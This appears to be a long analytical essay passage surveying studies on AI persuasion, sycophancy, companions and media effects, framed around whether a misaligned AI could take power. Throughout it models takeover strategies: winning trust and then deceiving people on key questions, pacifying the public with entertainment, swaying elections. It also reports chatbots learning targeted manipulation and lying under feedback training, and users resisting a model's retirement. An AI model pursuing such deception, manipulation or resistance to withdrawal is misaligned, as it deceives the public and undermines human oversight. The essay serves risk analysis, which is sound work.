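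Another is a gain of 3.5 pp from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. This figure is the difference between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, and the changes may have had nothing to do with persuasion, so the figure does not predict how much a developer would gain by trying to make a model persuasive. It shows that a routine update can increase persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in scale, for which the same trend implies a gain of 3.2 pp.

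To make the chatbot more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. This added 2.3 pp for the open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 pp for the leading commercial ones. The effect of one open model, small enough to run on a good laptop, rose from about 6 pp to 9 pp, level with the older GPT-4o.

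In Hackenburg's study, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 percentage points on average and never by more than 1. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in Hackenburg's study had only what a participant had written about the issue and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that has handled someone's email for years would have far more information, and these experiments didn't test how much that would help.

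The model's instructions made a larger difference. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. A model told to appeal to the participant's moral values shifted opinions less than one told only to be persuasive.

Across the whole study, 81% of the AI models' checkable claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, only 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

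The evidence suggests that lies persuade no better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of the study, made the same point to Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce a great many claims may turn to false ones because it runs short of true ones.

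Participants also seem bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. A misaligned AI would therefore run little risk of having its lies noticed, at least within a single conversation.

### Voters and conspiracy theorists

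Few people have firm views on the details of British policy, so changing opinions that people care about is a harder test for a chatbot. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tried this on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, with chatbots that argued for real candidates in national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

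The American figures are more relevant to an AI that has to change settled opinions. The effect was probably small because Americans had already heard almost everything there was to hear about Trump, so a chatbot that persuades by supplying information had little to add. Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the work cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. Knowing this might have made them more resistant, but it also meant that they had agreed to listen.

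*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, although such beliefs are supposed to be even harder to change. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 responded to that evidence. For example, it explained burning jet fuel to people who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks. The 20% is a relative figure, so someone who started at 80 on the belief scale would typically finish at about 64. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

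Other researchers have since tried similar conversations on other beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election became less confident in those claims after an AI checked them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar effect in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, was less impressed. He pointed out in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. He thought the needs that had drawn them to it were unchanged.

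It is unclear why these effects lasted when most of the shift on British policy faded. They may have lasted partly because the follow-up came sooner. The AI had also directly answered participants' own reasons for believing something false, and they were unlikely to come across better evidence for it afterwards. By contrast, someone who has changed their mind about a tax will soon hear good arguments on the other side. If this is right, a misaligned AI could more easily convince people of truths that suited it than maintain a falsehood that daily life kept contradicting. However, Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories.

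### Why the effects could be smaller in ordinary life

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, most of them for money. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests they didn't find the conversations too tedious. Still, hardly anyone starts a 14-minute argument about policy with a campaign's chatbot in their free time. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and found that they reacted worse if it was trying to change their opinion and worse if it used an AI. Messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so a very persuasive chatbot could have less effect than a mediocre television advertisement if few people talk to it.

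The participants also heard only one side. In a real dispute, somebody would answer the AI's 37 claims, possibly with another AI. Showing that two or three of them were plainly false might be enough to discredit the rest.

Some of the measured shift may come from people giving the answer they think the researchers want after a pleasant conversation, rather than from a change of mind. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness is a hard way to explain an effect still present months later. That is true of the 1.9 percentage points that lasted, but it doesn't show whether the other 11 were real changes of mind.

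Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to do things such as sign a real petition or give money to charity. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, a larger effect than most of those on opinions. But they found no correlation between how far AI moved people's attitudes and how far it moved their behaviour. This weakens any forecast that uses questionnaires about opinions to predict how people will act, whether it predicts a lot of influence or very little.

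### Why a future AI could do better

Most of these studies also measured a single conversation with a stranger. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argues that an AI wouldn't need to persuade anybody permanently, as long as people trusted it more than other sources and came back before the effect wore off. That makes the fading much less reassuring, because people use the same assistant every day, and the 1.9 pp is only what remains if the AI never raises the subject again.

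Researchers have barely begun to study the effect of repeated conversations. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 Italian adults discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model once a week for four weeks. That is four times as much contact as in most experiments, but still very little compared with a companion that someone talks to every night. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, treats the ability to build a relationship as separate from the ability to persuade. If that is right, the experiments have tested only persuasion. Nobody can infer the effect of a long relationship with a chatbot from a fifteen-minute conversation with an unfamiliar one.

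The models will also improve, and a developer who wanted a persuasive model could train one far more than anyone has in these experiments. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg's team used to train the model that picked replies. But training a model to pick replies did little for the commercial models, and some theories of communication hold that psychology limits how far anyone can be persuaded. Current data can't show where those limits are.

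A misaligned AI could also do things that no chatbot in an experiment could, such as choosing the moment, deciding what news a person sees beforehand, and presenting real documents. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy. Its example is convincing someone, with evidence, that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The post says an AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to. This limit seems sensible, although it is based on reasoning about what powerful AIs could do and not on experiments.

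### Whether evolution has made people hard to fool

A deeper obstacle may be that people evolved to resist manipulation. Those who believed whatever they heard would have lost food and allies to liars, so evolution should have favoured people who were hard to manipulate as well as people who were good at manipulating. Barnes sees this as a reason to expect few easy tricks for changing what people do, at least for a source they have no reason to trust. She adds that MKUltra, the CIA's secret research programme on mind control, had little success, though she suspects it was badly run. She also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money campaigns spent.

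The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the fullest case for this view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He observes that communication has to benefit listeners, or they would stop listening and speakers would have no reason to talk. People therefore need ways to filter what they hear, which he calls "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already know, judge the arguments for it, and keep track of who has been right before and who has a reason to mislead them. Mercier thinks that when these filters fail, people are more likely to reject something true than to accept something false.

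Much of Mercier's evidence is historical. In the Korean War, Chinese camps subjected thousands of American prisoners to intense political indoctrination, but only 21 chose to stay with the communist side when the war ended. Nazi propaganda worked best in places that were already antisemitic. He also argues that many absurd beliefs are shallow. Many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child abuse ring, but almost none of them acted as if children were really locked in a basement there, although one man did go there with a rifle.

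The AI experiments fit Mercier's theory better than one might expect. The chatbots were most persuasive when they offered facts and arguments, which are what vigilant people should respond to. Good arguments can also persuade listeners who don't trust the speaker, and according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), the conversations with GPT-4 worked even on people who strongly distrusted AI. Still, a reason to suspect the source can make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it politically biased.

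But our filters for judging arguments evolved among people who talked at human speed and had neighbours who could contradict them. These filters protect a listener only if they catch some of the bad arguments. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and the participants in Hackenburg's experiments evidently didn't spot the false ones.

A more serious problem for the evolutionary argument is that it applies to sources people distrust, and an AI could first earn their trust by being useful, like the assistant Barnes imagined. Mercier's filters would not stop this, because they lead people to trust sources with a good record. An AI that expected to gain from waiting could be honest for years and mislead people only on the few questions that decided who was in control.

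Mercier's account leaves people some defence. Trust depends on a speaker's interests as well as their competence, which is why people check a car dealer's advice more carefully than a mechanic friend's. Trust is also fairly specific, so someone who relies on an assistant for recipes and tax forms need not believe what it says about its own intentions. If people had good reason to think an AI had goals of its own, its record on tax forms would count for much less. An AI's usefulness therefore earns it the most trust when nobody has looked for a hidden goal, or when people have looked and found none.

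### From one opinion to general contentment

Nobody has shown that the effects of repeated conversations add up, and there are reasons to doubt it. The second conversation would repeat many of the claims in the first, and in the meantime people would hear from friends, newspapers and other AIs. If each conversation did add the 1.9 pp that remain after ten months, an AI would need about seven conversations to produce a lasting shift of 13 pp on one issue. Doing this for 20 issues would take about 33 hours of each person's time, or under seven minutes a day for ten months, which people who use an assistant all day would hardly notice.

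Contentment also differs from the opinions in these studies because people can check it against their own lives, whereas the typical question concerned a policy that participants knew mainly from the news. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). People know a lot about their own circumstances, such as whether they can pay the rent. An AI could probably convince many people that a new law on data centres was harmless, but convincing them that they were doing well would be much harder without actual prosperity.

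However, an AI might be able to pacify people without changing anyone's mind. The experiments tested whether AI could get people to agree, sign petitions or donate money, whereas a misaligned AI would want most people to do nothing, which is what most people already do about most political questions. It could tell them what they hoped was true, and the filters Mercier describes are weakest against messages that fit what people believe.

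An AI would have difficulty persuading people who already objected. In the policy experiments, 48% of the participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to a human. That is a remarkable result for a quarter of an hour, but 52% still did not support the proposal, even though they had heard no opposing arguments and answered immediately afterwards, when the effect was strongest.

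## Whether absorbing media and AI companions make people passive

An AI could also try to keep the public quiet by occupying people with AI-made entertainment and AI companions for so many hours that they stop paying attention to who is running things. This would work only if someone could make such products very hard to put down, heavy users became dependent on them, and dependent users became politically passive. The evidence gets weaker with each step, but the last matters most, because someone who spends six hours a day on a phone can still vote, strike or join a protest.

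### How training can reward flattery

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on human ratings, which people give by comparing two replies or pressing a thumbs-up button. The developers train a reward model to predict these ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Engagement optimisation can work the same way, except that it rewards long conversations or return visits. In both cases the score measures only how the user reacted, so training also rewards flattery if users react to it as they would to a good answer.

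Even a slight taste for flattery can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters prefer a flattering reply to an honest one 55% of the time. A standard reward model would score the flattering reply 0.2 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 55/45. In theory, the usual training method then multiplies the odds of that reply by

e^(score difference / β)

where β sets how closely the chatbot has to stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that used to flatter people 10% of the time would now do it 45% of the time, though the raters barely preferred it.

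Companies can also train chatbots to increase the time users spend with them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues did this on Chai, a companion app whose chatbot was a small model even by the standards of the time. They trained a reward model to recognise replies that kept users talking and used it to reject the others. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%.

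In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot might learn to do for approval. They started with a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the replies that had pleased or annoyed these users most. Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds.

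| Simulated conversation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to go on with a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| A booking fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user's political question gives away their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

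In another version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice about their habits. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave the bad advice only to them. It treated everyone else properly, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were the same as before training. (Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate.)

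The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

Since the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The chatbot also planned only a reply or two ahead. When Williams and colleagues tried to train it over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse. So the experiment supports the claim that a system can learn selective manipulation that nobody intended, but provides little evidence about manipulation as part of a plan that takes years.

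A milder version of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

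Withdrawing one update didn't remove the general tendency toward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts whose writers had been voted at fault by other members. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

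The same researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that removes sycophancy therefore makes its product less attractive, at least at first.

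Researchers still disagree about what causes sycophancy in chatbots. Williams and colleagues note that some of it may come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates their replies. The titles of two more recent papers, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), suggest opposite views of whether training on human feedback (RLHF) is responsible. Many users believe companies make chatbots sycophantic on purpose to keep people engaged, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). People seem to notice flattery more readily than they noticed false claims in the persuasion experiments, so flattery is a riskier tool for an AI trying to avoid suspicion.

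### Who uses AI companions and how attached they become

Many people already use AI for company, but most of them do so infrequently. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and most used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products built for companionship.

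American teenagers report much more use of AI companions. In a survey by Common Sense Media, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI Companion Piece*, 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Romantic or flirtatious use was rare, at 8%. Among users, 80% put human friendships first and half said they distrusted the companion's information and advice.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even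 after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and some may have talked more because they were already lonely. There was also no group without a chatbot. Most participants were not heavy users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. People given the expressive voice talked longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet they were less dependent than text users once the researchers allowed for time spent, so a product can apparently take up more of someone's time without making them more dependent on it.

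Kirk and colleagues solved part of the problem by randomly varying the chatbot's behaviour. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that made it act like someone seeking a relationship, with jokes, personal disclosures and signs of caring, and they strengthened or weakened it. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the relationship-seeking versions became more attached. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their wish for AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign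 of dependence forming. One more person showed this pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version instead of political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

Four weeks of this gave no detectable benefit to mental health or loneliness. Moderately warm versions attracted people most, and the warmest ones put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most attractive level of warmth, so developers can't keep making chatbots more absorbing just by making them friendlier. They may find other ways to do so, and nobody in this trial was trying to create dependence.

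Studies of dedicated companion apps have mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with Replika for three weeks while others played word games. On average, using Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and links continued companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. That about a quarter of respondents stopped within a year suggests these products are not very hard to give up yet.

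*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) also finds lower well-being among people who use chatbots for companionship, especially heavy users. This doesn't establish that companions cause unhappiness, because unhappy people may be more likely to look for one. If companions do make people lonely and miserable, that would weaken the argument that an AI could use them to keep people content. Isolation might still help a misaligned AI, since people who see little of each other will find it harder to organise. However, the companion trials measured loneliness, attachment and mood, and didn't test whether users became less likely to vote or protest.

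### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In the best-known case of people becoming attached to an AI system, the attachment made them more active. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT, and users protested online under the slogan "#keep4o". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold and soulless. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

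OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped the personality of the next two versions of GPT-5. The company finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were upset enough to build their own versions.

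*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts, of which 27% expressed some emotional attachment of this kind. Other users complained that OpenAI had taken away a tool they had built their work around, and paying customers objected to losing the choice of model. In a much larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies 6,262, or 11%, as collective action by the movement.

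People liked GPT-4o and complained when it was retired, which doesn't require the model to have planned its own rescue. A sycophantic model could strengthen such a campaign without planning to, because it encourages its users in whatever they want to do, including writing to the company that is about to retire it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who saw this as a safety problem, since users may come to oppose the removal of a model that is good at pleasing them.

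The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six months longer. In the waiting argument, that is a small increase in q, the AI's yearly chance of keeping its position. Such users would help a misaligned AI that its developer wanted to withdraw, and might help it more if some of them worked for the developer. But the campaign eventually failed, because OpenAI built a replacement that most people were happy with and waited until few still used the old model. The case is better evidence that attached users will defend an AI than that they will lose interest in public affairs.

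### What television did to political life

To find out whether absorbing media make people passive, we have to look at older media, which have existed long enough for researchers to measure their political effects. The closest match to the pacification argument comes from East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but those around Dresden could not, because the signal didn't reach them. Since geography decided who could watch, *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) could separate the effect of television from the opinions that might lead someone to watch it. The study used surveys that the East German regime had kept secret.

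The surveys showed that people who watched the Western channels were happier with their lives than other East Germans, and that they also supported the regime more. Kern and Hainmueller argue that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable, and that the news programmes did less to undermine the regime than Western governments had hoped.

The regime nevertheless collapsed in the autumn of 1989. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), published by The Monkey Cage, summarises a later article by Kern. He found that protest did not spread faster or further where people could receive West German broadcasts, although many scholars believed that West German news had spread the revolution by showing people that others were protesting. His result also counts against the pacifying effect. If years of entertainment had pacified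 the viewers who told a survey they were more satisfied with the regime, they should have been slower to protest, and evidently they weren't.

In Italy, entertainment television had political effects that nobody seems to have planned. Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, reached different towns at different times in the early 1980s. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) compared towns that received it early with towns that received it later. Before 1985 the network showed only light entertainment, and Berlusconi had no party. Yet when he first ran for office in 1994, his party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in the early towns, and the difference lasted for five elections.

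The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, who had been either very young or elderly when the network arrived. People who had watched it as children grew up less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded, which Durante and colleagues think made them more open to populist rhetoric. This suggests that AI-made entertainment could do harm, but the viewers kept voting, and slightly more of them voted for Berlusconi. Such entertainment would help an AI that wanted a particular candidate to win more than one that only wanted people to stay passive.

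The strongest evidence that entertainment causes passivity comes from the United States. Because television reached American cities in different years, the economist Matthew Gentzkow could estimate its effect on voting in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006). Turnout fell after television arrived, and he estimated that it accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. People read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which covered more politics, and they knew less about politics as a result. The effect on turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered but television mostly did not.

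In this case an absorbing medium did reduce political participation, apparently simply because it was more entertaining than newspapers. AI-made entertainment could do the same. But the Americans who stopped voting were probably those who cared least about the result, and other Americans organised the civil rights movement and the protests against the Vietnam War in the same television era. A takeover through pacification would have to affect the people who organise such movements, and we can learn little about them from average turnout.

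### What happens when people gain or lose access to the internet

People surrounded by entertainment may not look for political information even when it is free. David Yang and Yuyu Chen tested this on about 1,800 university students in Beijing in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave some of the students free software to get around China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on the foreign news sites it unblocked.

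But this indifference was easy to overcome. For four months, Chen and Yang paid some students to answer quizzes about stories on those sites. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They became better informed, trusted the government less and grew more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. Their roommates learned only a little from them. An AI that relied on distraction could count on most people not looking for bad news about it, but people whose attention was drawn to the news might keep reading it.

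Social media seem to have the opposite effect to a sedative. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who did so spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised and they were slightly happier. They also used Facebook less after the experiment, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

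In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe a larger trial, run before the presidential election. They paid some of the 19,857 Facebook users and some of the 15,585 Instagram users in the trial to stay off the platform for six weeks. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online, and had almost no effect on whether people voted. If these platforms had been making their users passive, leaving should have increased participation.

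Online media can also help people protest. The Russian social network VK spread faster in some cities than in others, partly because of where its founder's fellow students came from. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova used this chance variation to study VK's effect on the 2011 protests against electoral fraud. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), they estimate that a 10% increase in VK users made a protest 4.6% more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%.

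VK also made the average citizen of a city with many users slightly more favourable to the government. The researchers conclude that it made protest easier to organise, and they don't think it did so by spreading criticism. A survey of public contentment would have missed that the minority who opposed the government could gather in the street more easily.

### Whether an AI could hold attention and keep people calm

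A system designed only to hold attention will often make people angry. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm showed them more political posts that were angry or hostile towards the other side, and people said they didn't prefer the political posts it picked. If present trends in engagement optimisation continue, people could well end up furious as well as distracted, which would make them hard to govern.

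Holding attention and keeping people calm are separate goals, though, and an AI could pursue both. Suppose a feed can show someone an outrageous political clip that would hold them for ten minutes or a dating show that would hold them for nine. A system that only maximises viewing time would pick the clip, while one that also slightly penalises anger would pick the dating show and lose just a minute. The loss is small because the dating show is a good substitute, and an AI that can generate entertainment on demand could nearly always make one.

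The Chinese government already tries to distract people with social media posts written by officials posing as ordinary citizens. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) uses leaked records to estimate that the government produces about 448 million of these posts a year. Most of them avoid arguing with critics and instead praise the country or change the subject. This shows what officials think will work, but it doesn't prove that the posts calm anybody. An AI could follow the same strategy with much better material.

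AI companions might keep people passive more effectively than social media does, because a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't connect people who share grievances. If people spent their social media hours with companions instead, they would lose some of what made protest easier in Russia. This is a guess, and the users who campaigned for GPT-4o are a reason to doubt it, since they found one another within days of losing the chatbot.

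Heavy users don't seem ready to hand politics over to AI either. The ChatGPT and Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) were ambivalent about AI in politics. One thought it might choose candidates better than people do, but many wanted to keep citizenship and government for humans, however much they liked their chatbots. Some AI tools may even increase participation. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) cites research finding that websites that match voters with parties can raise interest in politics and intention to vote. The chatbot tested in that paper made people curious to explore the issues further.

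An AI would also need to control much more than one app. Most people use several, and if one became soothing and slightly dull, a competitor could draw its users away with outrage. A calming strategy would work only if the AI influenced most of the large platforms, or if the companies that run them all relied on AIs with the same aim. By then it would already have a great deal of power, and distraction would help it keep that power more than gain it.

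Even the more absorbing products imagined in fiction don't stop all protest. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes a social network full of AI-made videos and, later, AI friends. By summer 2027 in the story, teenagers spend 55% more time on social media than before the network appeared, and many young adults have no close human friends. People still protest about unemployment, and their protests make the national news but are too small to change much.

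Even an AI that controlled every feed might be unable to distract people who had lost something they cared about. In October 1989, East Germans could watch West German comedies any evening, but hundreds of thousands of them went out to demonstrate. An AI could probably keep most people entertained most of the time, but it would also have to avoid giving them a reason to stop watching.

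## How influence over voters and leaders could become political power

Even if people are well entertained, they still hold elections, and the officials they elect decide which AI systems get access to weapons, money and power stations. A misaligned AI that wanted political power could try to influence millions of voters or the few people who make these decisions. Winning an election would require a small average effect on a very large number of people, while guiding a government would require a large effect on particular people who have colleagues, rivals and lawyers around them.

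### What a small shift does to an election

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI talks to 30% of the voters in an election with two candidates. The conversations raise support for its preferred candidate among these voters by 4 pp, and 40% of that shift lasts until election day. The candidate's share of the whole vote then rises by

0.30 × 4 pp × 0.40 = 0.48 pp

If 0.48% of voters switch to a candidate who would have lost with 49.7%, that candidate wins with 50.18%. The opponent loses the same votes, so the gap changes by 0.96 percentage points. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, which gave him the presidency, so a shift of this size can decide who governs a large country.

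The example's assumptions favor the AI. It assumes that 40% of the shift lasts, but in the experiments on British policy, only about 15% remained after several months. With 15%, the result moves by 0.18 percentage points. The example also treats points on an opinion scale as votes, but someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for the other one.

Even a much larger effect would leave plenty of opposition. If the AI reached every voter and shifted support by 10 percentage points, and none of that shift faded, an even race would end 60 to 40. Ronald Reagan won by almost that much in 1984, and the Democrats still kept control of the House of Representatives. An AI with this kind of influence could decide a close race, but the losing side would keep its legislators, newspapers and donors.

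### Why campaigns rarely change votes

Real campaigns have far less effect than the example assumes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign leaves a random part of its target voters alone, and researchers later compare how the two groups vote. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the highest estimate they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

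If an AI were only as persuasive as an ordinary campaign and contacted 30% of voters shortly before the election, it would gain its candidate fewer than 400 votes in a million.

The nine new experiments tested door-to-door conversations, which researchers expected to work best. In 2015 and 2016, canvassers asked people which issue was most important to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. A persuasive chatbot would do much the same, though with more facts. Nearly all of these experiments found no effect on how people voted.

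Kalla and Broockman think this is because voters have already heard whatever they care to know by the last weeks of a campaign, and otherwise rely on the party label. Contact more than two months before an election shifted opinion by about 2 percentage points when researchers measured it immediately (the estimate is imprecise), but the effect had disappeared when they measured again. Persuasion worked better where there was no party label. In ballot measures, which let citizens vote directly on a law, the average effect was 3.2 percentage points.

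An AI would therefore probably have the most influence on questions that the parties haven't yet taken sides on. A local vote on a data centre, or a primary between candidates who disagree about regulating AI, would be an easier target than a presidential election. Few people pay attention to such contests, but the results determine where companies can build and who is on the ballot in the general election.

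In these experiments, the opposing campaign couldn't have cancelled out the effect by aiming its reply at the voters who had been contacted, because it didn't know which ones they were. However, all the voters heard both sides from newspapers, broadcasters and friends. An AI that had no rival and chose most of what people read would change that, and an experiment with leaflets can't show what would happen then.

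Campaigns can also win more votes by finding out who is persuadable. Working America, the organisation that employed the canvassers, ran large experiments early in the campaign, identified the groups that responded and concentrated on them. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, and the experiments identify persuadable groups only in some elections. But an AI assistant with millions of users could run them continuously during ordinary conversations, so the average effect of past campaigns may be a poor guide to what it could achieve.

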